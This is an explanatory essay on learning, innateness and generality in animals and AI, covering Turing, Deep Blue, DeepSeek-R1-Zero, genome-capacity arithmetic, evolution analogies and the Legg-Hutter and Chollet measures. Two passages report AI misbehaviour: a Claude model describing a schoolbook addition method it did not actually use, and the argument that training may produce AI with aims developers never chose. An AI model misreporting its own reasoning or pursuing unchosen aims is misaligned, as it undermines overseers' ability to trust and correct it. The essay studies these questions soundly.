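# Learning, generality and predictability: does the ability to learn what was never built in make a system broadly capable and harder to predict?

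## The claim and the two arguments in it

Learning is a lasting change that experience causes in what an animal or a machine can do. A different experience would have caused a different change. A skill is pre-programmed, or built in, if evolution or a designer put it there before the experience. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hold that broad competence comes from the ability to learn things that were not built in, and that this ability also makes a system's behaviour in new settings harder to predict.

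*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the usual illustration. Bees make hives and beavers make dams, but neither animal can do the other's work. People can learn both skills by watching the animals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought the AI programs of their day were like the bee and the beaver. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play checkers. They granted that people are much better at some kinds of thinking than at others and that human intelligence may not be "truly general". They claimed only that it applies far more widely than the intelligence of other animals.

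Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* They argue that our distant ancestors never worked with skyscrapers or moon rockets, so natural selection could not have favored genes for those specific skills, and people must have learned them. Their rule of thumb is to judge generality, or breadth of competence, by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. A mouse can learn its way through a maze, but a human can learn stranger and more complicated things and combine them better. They concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

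### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The idea that a machine contains only what somebody put into it is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that nobody should expect the engine to originate ideas, and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." People tend to remember that sentence with an "only" in it, which makes it a statement about what machines cannot do. Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he argued against the version with "only" but noted in a footnote that Lovelace had not used the word. Her remark about originating ideas still suggests a similar limit.

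Turing had two replies, and only the second concerns learning. The first was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what to expect of them or had done so in a hurry and got it wrong. He argued that people who think a machine cannot surprise its programmer wrongly assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. This reply applies to any program, including one whose every line the programmer wrote and remembers.

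Turing's second reply began with an estimate of how long it would take to program a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if none of their work had to be discarded. Because "some more expeditious method seems desirable," he proposed writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever had just led up to it, and a punishment signal would make it less likely to. He had taught one small machine a few things this way, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

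In the earliest well-known statement of the worry about learning machines, Turing wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside the machine, though he added in the same sentence that the teacher might still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

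Turing also asked how a machine can learn new rules if its rules already describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that there are two sets of rules. The rules for learning stay the same, while the rules the machine picks up along the way are more modest and hold only temporarily. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

### Written programs and trained networks

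Deep Blue is an example of a system whose competence was written in by people. The program looked ahead through sequences of moves and scored each resulting position, roughly by adding up values for its features. It recognised about 8,000 features. One table, for instance, scored rooks by the column they stood on, based on which pawns were in the way and how close the column was to the centre of the board. The designers chose the features and set most of the values by hand, and grandmasters compiled a book of about 4,000 opening positions. Automatic tools helped in a couple of places. One showed that the hand-set values for pawns sheltering a king were too low, so the team raised them. But for nearly any number in the scoring system, one could have asked a member of the team why it was there. The team did not write a list of moves, so they could not foresee each move the program would make.

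The AI systems that people now use for conversation, programming and research are instead neural networks, which are large mathematical structures of simple connected units. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that the weights do much to determine the network's output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights before release. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, because the model gets its ability to do a task from data and nobody writes instructions for the task. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes without an engineer specifying how, and later layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

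For a language model, the first and longest stage of training consists of predicting text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. The training program then compares this with the word that did come next. If *w* stands for all the weights together and *p*(*w*) for the probability that the model gave to the correct word, a standard measure of error, or loss, is

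L(*w*) = −log *p*(*w*).

A model that gave the correct word a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. The program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss and moves all of them a small step in the direction that reduces it:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (gradient of L at old *w*),

where the gradient collects those calculated effects and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then it does the same with more text, an enormous number of times over. The engineers choose the network's layout, the text, the loss and the step size. They do not choose the final value of a single weight, and looking at one weight would tell them next to nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares sum up the difference in the title of another page of their supplement, *Grown, Not Crafted*.

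A later stage usually involves reinforcement learning, the modern form of Turing's rewards and punishments. The model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. A clear public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers skipped the usual step of showing the model worked solutions, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The rewards depended on whether the answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. For each question the model produced a group of answers, and the training program made those that scored better than the rest of the group more probable.

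During this training the model began to check its own work, go back over earlier steps and try different strategies. DeepSeek's developers did not reward these habits directly, but the habits spread because answers that included them were right more often. The developers said they had provided "the right incentives" instead of teaching the model how to solve a problem, a passage that the textbook-style introduction *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats. The model also picked up unwanted habits. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the next version the developers added a reward for keeping to one language.

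R1-Zero, however, started from a model that had already been trained to predict text. Turing had seen why something like this would be necessary. If a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, which is very little. He wanted the teacher to have other channels for giving the pupil orders in a language.

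All of this happens before release. A finished model can also improve within a single session by using what it has just read or tried, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a user might invent a cipher, type in five coded sentences with their solutions and ask for the solution to a sixth. The model may solve it, although its training data cannot have contained that cipher. What it learned does not carry over to the next user's session. Continual learning also happens after release, but it persists from one session to the next. It may come from further changes to the weights, or from notes saved in one session and supplied in the next by the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

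### Argument A: from learning to breadth

The first argument concerns where broad competence comes from. It has three premises.

A1. No designer can store in a system the skills for tasks that nobody foresaw. (For animals, put evolution in the designer's place, and tasks that no ancestor faced in place of tasks that nobody foresaw.)

A2. Broadly competent systems do such tasks.

A3. If a system has a skill that nobody stored in it, the system learned that skill.

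Conclusion: the breadth of broadly competent systems comes from learning.

The moon rocket argument has this form. Genes could not carry rocketry (A1), people build rockets (A2), and so people learned how to build them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky similarly point out that humans left footprints on the Moon although none of their ancestors had ever had to cope with anything like a vacuum. Yudkowsky and Soares do not state A3 as a separate step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because A1 and A2 establish only that the skill was not built in, not where it came from.

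Turing's calculation about the sixty programmers supports a weaker claim than A1. He thought that writing the whole program by hand would take far too long, but he did not say that it was impossible. A1 is the stronger claim that for some tasks no amount of labour would be enough, because nobody knows beforehand what the tasks will be.

The conclusion is about systems that already have broad competence. It does not imply that any system able to learn will become broadly competent, so a program that learns to filter junk mail and does nothing else is not a counterexample.

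### Argument B: from learning to unpredictability

The second argument is that the same ability makes a system harder for the people who build and use it to predict. A reader may accept either argument without the other. Someone could agree that breadth comes from learning and still think that trained systems are fairly predictable, or could find them hard to predict but attribute their breadth more to what the designers put in.

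B1. Designers specify how a system learns, and not what it will learn.

B2. The system's observed behaviour does not settle what it has learned.

B3. A general learner meets settings, and has options, that nobody listed in advance.

B4. It may go on learning after release.

Conclusion: its behaviour in new settings is harder to predict than that of a system whose skills its designers wrote.

B1 applies Turing's distinction between the two sets of rules to modern training. The fixed rule is the formula for changing the weights, which an engineer can write on one line. What the weights encode also depends on the data and the rewards. DeepSeek's developers knew exactly what they were rewarding in R1-Zero, but they still learned from watching it that it checked its own work and mixed languages.

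Testing a finished system may not show what it learned, which is the point of B2. Two systems *f* and *g* may agree on every question *x* in a test, so that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*), and still disagree on some question *y* outside it, so that *f*(*y*) ≠ *g*(*y*). *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example of how such differences can be hidden. An early Claude model could add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It would have answered 95 whether it had memorised a table of sums or carried the one as children learn to do at school. When the researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found a different method, in which one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two then combined. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method.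 Tracing is also limited, because Anthropic reports that even on short prompts it captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

B3 is the premise that depends on breadth. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster, whose designer has bread in mind and which may catch fire if somebody puts cloth in it. The designer of a narrow device can at least try to list what people will put into it. They thought no such list was possible for a system that works across thousands of different contexts, including some that no human has yet encountered. Such a system also has more options for how to act. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point to the millions of different things that modern people do to get fed, very few of which resemble anything their ancestors did. Someone who knew only that humans seek food, and what they had eaten on the savannah, would not have predicted supermarkets or salaries.

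B4 is the further premise that the system may change after its developers examine it. If its weights change after release, or its harness builds up notes from week to week, then the developers tested an earlier version. The premise includes the word "may" because this varies from product to product. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes begins every session in the same condition, so for such a system the argument has to rest on B1, B2 and B3.

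## What counts as learned and what counts as built in

Both arguments depend on distinguishing skills that came from experience from skills that were there beforehand. The word "innate" is too ambiguous to make this distinction, because biologists have used it in at least three senses, which *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* lists. A behaviour may count as innate because it does not depend on experience, because it always takes the same rigid form, or because different species share it, each with some features of its own. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to, and a rigid habit may have been learned. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a count of more than two dozen uses and chooses "acquired independently of learning", which is also the sense that matters for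 arguments A and B.

### A test for learning

A skill is built in with respect to an experience if the same animal or machine would still have it, in the same form, had that experience been different. It is learned if it would be missing, or would have changed to match the new experience. The match matters because a skill can depend on an experience without being learned from it. A foal that gets no milk will never walk, but foals don't learn to walk from milk, and a different supply of milk would not give them a different walk.

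Biologists have run something close to this test on deer mice. Closely related species dig very different burrows, some with much longer and more complex tunnels. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, reports that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so the style of burrow is built in. By contrast, a human baby adopted into a Korean family grows up speaking Korean wherever its biological parents came from.

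Whether a skill counts as learned or built in can depend on how one describes it. A child who speaks Korean might not speak it if raised by another family, but would speak some language after almost any ordinary upbringing. Zador gives a similar example from the rat's brain, where certain cells become active only when the animal is in a particular place and together make up a map. Young pups form a map the first time they explore open ground outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is built in. The map's contents are learned, and the rat forms a new map in a new environment.

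In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished closed programs, whose complete instructions are in the DNA, from open programs, which can take in further information during the animal's life. He thought that most instincts of insects and lower invertebrates were closed and that most behaviour of higher animals was open. A gosling, for example, has a built-in tendency to follow a parent, but it has to learn from experience who the parent is, and it may settle on the wrong animal. Some invertebrates have open programs too, such as the solitary wasp, which learns where its nest is.

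An open program may leave little to be learned. The gosling's leaves one thing open, which is what to follow, and learning it only enables the gosling to follow. So evidence that a species learns does not show that it can learn many things.

Other biologists have objected to the word "program". *More on how and why* argues that it falsely suggests that control runs only from genes to development, when the cell and its surroundings also affect which genes are read and how. Mayr allowed for some of this when he wrote that a turkey's courtship display runs on a program in its nervous system, which its genes helped to form but no longer control directly. The objection is weaker against the test above, which concerns only what would happen if the experience changed and doesn't require any view of how genes work.

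### What fits in a genome

How much could evolution have built into a brain? Zador compares the information in the human genome with the information needed to list the brain's connections, which are called synapses. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the capacity is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes about 10¹⁴ synapses. To record where one synapse leads, the list has to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, and this takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list would therefore need

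10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

This is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity (Zador rounds it to six orders of magnitude), even if the genome described only the brain and the list left out connection strengths. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, since even one bit per synapse would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. The marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would also be far too small.

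The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room for a list of all the connections between the worm's neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so by the same method the list takes about 58,000 bits, roughly the size of a short text file. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

A genome can contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of the wires, so people need not learn everything the genome has no room to list. The single rule "join each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to connect a billion neurons in a grid. Zador admits that a grid is not a very interesting brain, but the example shows that short instructions can specify a large number of connections. The genome's size therefore limits how much information evolution can have put into a brain, but not how many synapses that information can affect or how much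 behaviour it can produce.

Zador argues that much animal skill is innate, since some animals can do things before they have had time to learn them. Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. He argues that even a very clever learning method could not explain this, and that evolution gave these animals brains already structured for such tasks. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper on artificial networks, supports the idea that this is possible. In its experiment, researchers compressed a network's weights into a much smaller artificial "genome", then used the genome to set a network's starting weights, aiming for good performance without any training.

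The examples are stronger for spiders than for people, whom Zador calls an outlier that may spend more time learning than any other animal. His calculation also has little bearing on premise A1, which is about tasks no ancestor faced, because even a genome with unlimited room would have no instructions for building moon rockets.

### Built-in biases in what animals learn

Built-in structure also affects what an animal learns from a given experience. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed this in a 1966 experiment, which *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes along with the work that followed. Rats drank saccharin-sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. An injection or a dose of radiation then made some of the rats ill, while others received electric shocks to the feet. When the experimenters later tested the taste separately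 from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

This crossover makes the design persuasive. If tastes were simply easier to learn about, both groups should have avoided the taste. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided everything more.

The experiment had no control groups, however, and there was another possible explanation. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that illness makes rats wary of new tastes for a while, and that shock makes them briefly wary of new sights and sounds, whether or not they have learned any connection. In 1981 they therefore gave each rat one cue, either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either illness or shock. The next day each rat received the other punishment without the cue, so that all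 the rats had experienced both. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before shock, or the saccharin if it had come before illness. Rats given the other two pairings showed no sign of having learned anything.

To check whether adult rats had learned from earlier meals that stomach trouble comes from food, Domjan and his colleagues tested pups five days old, and later pups one day old. At five days a pup's eyes and ears are still closed, so the experimenters replaced the light with the feel of a cardboard floor. Pups that became ill avoided the taste but not the cardboard, and pups that received shocks did the reverse. Experience before birth might still explain this, but Domjan finds a genetic basis more plausible. He estimates that fewer than a dozen papers have tested the full pattern, despite its fame.

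The rat learns to avoid saccharin, since a rat that had never been ill after tasting it would drink it. Its readiness to connect illness with taste is built in. This readiness is a prior, a built-in assumption that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit the same data. In the original experiment the light, the noise and the taste all came before the illness, so the rat's experience was consistent with any of them being the cause.

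Every learner needs a prior of some kind. Zador uses the puzzle of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would say 10, but the formula

*f*(*n*) = 2*n* + (4/3)(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, and then gives 42. The data cannot rule it out. A learner that answers 10 must already favour simple formulas. A mathematical result known as the "no free lunch" theorem makes the general point that any learning method will do badly on some kinds of data.

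### A game program that starts with the rules

Marcus's paper is about programs that the AI company DeepMind built to play board games, among them AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. They became stronger than any human by playing against themselves. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started "*tabula rasa*", as a blank slate. Marcus argues that this was not so, and he uses a formula to say why:

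cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*),

where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to it.

DeepMind's programmers built in much more than that. The programs started with the rules of the game, the layout of the board and Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible moves and replies and keeping statistics on how they turn out. Their networks used convolution, a wiring pattern that lets a network recognise the same shape anywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change the game. The programmers left this out of AlphaZero's version for chess, where it isn't true.

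Marcus is right about all of these. If AlphaZero had played different games against itself, its rules and search method would have been the same, but it would have evaluated positions differently. Evaluation is also where it differs most from Deep Blue. Both programs had the rules and a search method built in, but Deep Blue's designers chose most of how it evaluated positions, whereas AlphaZero learned this from its own games.

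Marcus also argues that the built-in parts explain some of the programs' strength. As evidence, he compares them with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which had no built-in rules or tree search and started with little more than the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He assumes that this system could not have reached the same level at Go, which seems likely, but he cites no experiment. He suspects that DeepMind tried it and did not report the failure, though he says this is a guess.

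His paper is more useful on breadth. Each version of the program could play only one game, on a board of one size. A person who knows Go can also say whether there are more black stones than white, or play to lose on purpose, and the program could do neither. It learned a great deal, but its designers had built it in a way that let it learn only one kind of thing.

### Frozen weights and single sessions

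Many language models have weights that stay fixed after release, but their abilities are still learned, because training on different text would have produced different abilities. Similarly, a person who can no longer form new memories may still speak the French they learned at school. Argument A can therefore apply to a model with frozen weights.

A model that learns only within a session is harder to classify. Its skill with the invented cipher depends on experience, since it would have solved a different cipher if the user had typed one in. But learning is supposed to be a lasting change, and this one disappears when the session ends. It seems most sensible to call it learning that lasts for a session, and to say so each time, since a session may be long enough for a good deal of work. If the harness saves the solution and supplies it next week, the model and its notes together have learned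 the cipher for longer than a session, even though no weight has changed.

In-context learning also complicates premise B1, that designers specify how a system learns. Designers specify the training procedure, but nobody wrote the procedure by which the model works out a cipher from five examples. The model acquired that procedure in training. In Turing's terms, training has produced some of the rules for learning as well as the rules that a pupil picks up, so designers specify less than B1 implies.

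### Evolution as a learner

Some biologists, including Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry (2016), describe evolution itself as learning. Steven Frank develops the comparison in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026). He likens the regulatory connections between genes to a neural network's weights, the environments a lineage has lived through to training data, and new environments to the test. A lineage might evolve a nervous system that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or one that recognises snakes in general, much as a neural network can memorise its examples or find the pattern behind them.

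Very large networks do better on new cases than networks only just big enough to fit the data, although statisticians used to expect that a model with too many adjustable numbers would memorise its data and do badly on anything new. Frank predicts that, if the same holds for genes, organisms with more complex regulation should cope better with new conditions, so yeast should generalize more than bacteria. The paper contains no new data, and the prediction needs testing.

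Marcus objects that if evolution counts as learning, rock formations might as well count as a product of learning too. This is too harsh on Frank, because a lineage passes the test given above. With different snakes in its past, it would have evolved different ways of spotting them. But it was the lineage that learned, over many generations, so a young animal that fears snakes before it has met one has not itself learned that fear.

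To call something learned, one has to say which system learned it and over what period. If learning by a lineage counted, the bee's hive and the beaver's dam would be learned too, and Argument A would no longer distinguish people from bees.

### Is training more like evolution or like growing up?

A long-running dispute in AI safety concerns the same issue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but produced people who want many other things. They expect training to produce AI systems with aims that their developers did not choose. A related argument is that selection built brains that could learn, and human abilities then grew far faster than selection could have added them. On this view, training might likewise produce a system that gains abilities through its own learning faster than training could add them, a possibility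 that Soares has called a "sharp left turn".

The critical post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. It also notes that the argument can be made without assuming goals. In that version, evolution resembles the loss that training reduces, people do not try to reduce evolution's version of that loss, and so AI systems will not try to reduce theirs. The more important question is whether evolution is the right comparison for training.

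Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that evolution is a poor analogy for how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. For the analogy to hold, he says, an automated search must find the AI's algorithm, the search must do most of the design, and the resulting AI must be able to think without the search still running. He expects AGI to fail at least one of these conditions. People invented every well-known learning algorithm, and he thinks this is because automated search suits things that are very complicated but take little computation to run, like a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run but rest on fairly simple principles, so people can design them. Byrnes prefers to compare the engineers' code to the genome and training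 to a lifetime of learning.

| In AI | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' code | The conditions under which selection acts | The genome |
| Training | Natural selection | Growing up and learning |
| The released model | A brain with its instincts | An adult |
| Learning after release | Learning during a lifetime | An adult's further learning |

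Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, disputes the argument about ability. In most animals, what one generation learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass on. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Culture let humans pass on some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. These numbers are guesses, and it is doubtful whether an update in a brain can be compared with a generation of selection, but his explanation doesn't depend on the exact figures. He argues that human ability rose sharply because culture ended an enormous waste of learning, and that AI developers have no similar waste to end because they don't train billions of learners and then discard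 what each has learned.

Training also resembles learning within a lifetime more than evolution in how it changes a network. Zador points out that learning can change the connections in a brain directly, while evolution can change them only through the genome. Training changes a network's weights directly, and it can store facts in them that no human is born knowing, such as the capital of Mongolia. Zador does not think the match is exact, though, because an animal inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, and a network has to get much of that from its training data. He suggests that "supervised learning", a common kind of training, could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

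In-context learning gives some support to the other side. Byrnes knew that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be said to learn in a sense as it processed a text, but he doubted that this kind of learning could produce AGI by itself. Models with fixed weights have since become far more capable, and they can work out new tasks from examples without further training. An automated search found this ability, which makes these models closer to the evolutionary picture than Byrnes expected AGI to be.

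Argument A depends heavily on whether training is more like a lifetime or more like evolution. If it is like a lifetime, whatever breadth a model gets from training is learned in the ordinary sense. If it is like evolution, a newly released model has something more like instincts, and only what it picks up after release would count as learning in the way that a person's does. The test based on changing the experience gives a clear answer without the analogy. Different training data would have produced different skills, so the model learned its skills in training.

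The choice affects whether modern people count as evidence for Argument B. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite them as an outcome that nobody could have foreseen by looking only at the process that produced them. Pope replies that people on the savannah and people in cities are separate training runs, because each group learned throughout life from different experiences. In his view, evolution did not train people on the savannah and then release them into cities. If he is right, the difference between a hunter-gatherer and an office worker shows how much a learner depends on its upbringing, not how one trained model would behave when it meets something that was not in its training data.

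## Generality as tasks done and as tasks that can be learned

A system's generality can mean the range of tasks it can do now or the range it can learn to do. An office worker who can't track an antelope and a hunter-gatherer who can't fill in a spreadsheet are general in different and fairly limited ways in the first sense. In the second sense, they are about equally general and the range is much wider, because either could probably have learned the other's work by growing up in the other's place.

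In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) use this difference as one of two axes for sorting definitions of AGI. It separates AI that can do tasks as soon as it is switched on from AI that can learn to do them. The other axis is the scope of those tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

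The strength of the claim in Argument A depends on the first axis. If a broad system is one that can learn many things, its breadth depends on learning almost by definition. The claim needs more support if a broad system is one that can do many things now, because a designer might conceivably have built in all those skills.

### A table of answers and a learner that knows nothing

Two imaginary examples show that a system can be general in one sense without being general in the other. The first is a huge table in which its makers stored a good answer to every question anyone is likely to ask, on any subject. The second is a system that starts with no knowledge and at first fails every test, but can do almost any task well after an hour of practice.

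The table can do more than any person but cannot learn anything, while the learner can do nothing yet but can learn almost everything. Nobody could build the table in practice, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, even if most are nonsense. But real systems can be closer to the table or to the learner.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) raise the same problem by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly, but the adult knows more and makes fewer mistakes. They think the answer depends on how long one is willing to wait for a solution. Solving a hard problem immediately mostly takes experience, while solving it eventually may take only the patience to try every possible solution. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. LeCun takes a similar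 view. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he cited a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know.

A system can also learn a great deal and still work much like a lookup table. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has encountered with a suitable action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game. More data would fill the gaps between its stored cases but would not make it better at handling situations very different from them.

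His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

### Adding up performance in every environment

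Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and produces the next observation and the next reward.
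- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen reference computer. Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.
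- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess in round *k* earns 1/2ᵏ, so the rewards cannot total more than 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time, so V = 1/2. An agent that guesses at random among zero, one and two is right a third of the time, so V = 1/3. If the coins are biased, the best guess may be zero or two, and the agent has to learn this from the tosses.

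Goldfeder and colleagues count this as a definition of ability and not of adaptability. That is true of what the formula adds up, which is performance. But an agent does not know beforehand which environment it is in, so it cannot do well across all of them unless it adjusts to what happens. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent sees the same blank observation every time and earns a reward only when it switches between "up" and "down". A table with one stored answer for each observation would give the same answer forever and earn nothing. (A table with an entry for every possible history could score well, because the formula depends only on how an agent behaves and not on what is inside it.)

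Legg and Hutter also compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner. The learner keeps statistics on which action led to reward after each observation, then takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex. Deep Blue is useless in nearly every other environment. The crude learner does better than random behaviour in almost all of them, and Legg and Hutter conclude that it is more intelligent than Deep Blue.

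Nobody can check this by calculating the two totals, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter describe this as the definition's main drawback. They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Occam's razor is a way of choosing among hypotheses that fit the data, and it takes a further argument to show that success in simple environments should count for more. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter expect this choice to change K by only a small constant for any reasonable machine, but a change of 10 bits would multiply or divide a weight by about a thousand.

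### How much it took to acquire a skill

Chollet's objection to measuring performance is that developers can buy it, either by writing in what they know or by supplying more training data. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill at each task, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

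Here θ is the required skill and ω is the value that people place on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The sum covers all such courses. The other three quantities compare amounts of information with the length of the shortest program that can do the task:

- P, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the system has at the start.
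- E, for experience, is the relevant information in the training that is new to the system, added up step by step.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share still missing after one combines the system's starting state with the simplest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if the new situations call for nothing more.

Suppose that two systems learn a card game to the same standard, θ = 0.8. Both start with a tenth of the solution, so P = 0.1, and for both GD = 0.5. A teacher repeats the same ten lessons, each containing 4% of the solution. The first system reaches the standard after ten lessons, so E = 0.4. The second takes in very little at a time and needs 100 lessons. If, to keep the arithmetic simple, each lesson still offers it 4% that it has not absorbed, then E = 4. With ω = 1 and success certain, the results are

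first system: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8,

second system: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 4) ≈ 0.1.

The two would perform equally well in a card tournament, but by Chollet's measure the first is about eight times as intelligent. If the first also took the other 90 lessons, its score would not fall, because those lessons would contain nothing new to it. The imaginary table scores zero because its makers supplied the whole solution, which makes P = 1 and GD = 0.

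Goldfeder and colleagues also favour the "learn" side, and propose to measure a system by how fast it acquires new skills. They suggest that the field aim for AI that can learn to outdo people at any human task and can learn useful tasks that people cannot do, though they leave "useful" undefined. Speed alone is a less careful measure than Chollet's, which corrects for existing skill by including P. An experienced pianist will learn the organ faster than a beginner who is better at learning, because the pianist already has much of the skill.

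Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. Suppose that a program has to sort numbers into "yes" and "no", and has seen that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The short rule "yes if above zero" fits both. If −0.1 then turns out to be a "yes", the short rule gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores both examples and copies the nearer one gets it right. Chollet argues that the simplest program for past cases may discard information that a later case requires. But the example is invented, and Legg and Hutter's argument requires only that simplicity helps on average.

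Chollet's formula also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He made a set of puzzles called ARC as a practical substitute, the first in a series that now includes ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and draw the result. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. Solving the puzzles requires only ideas that he considers innate in people, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

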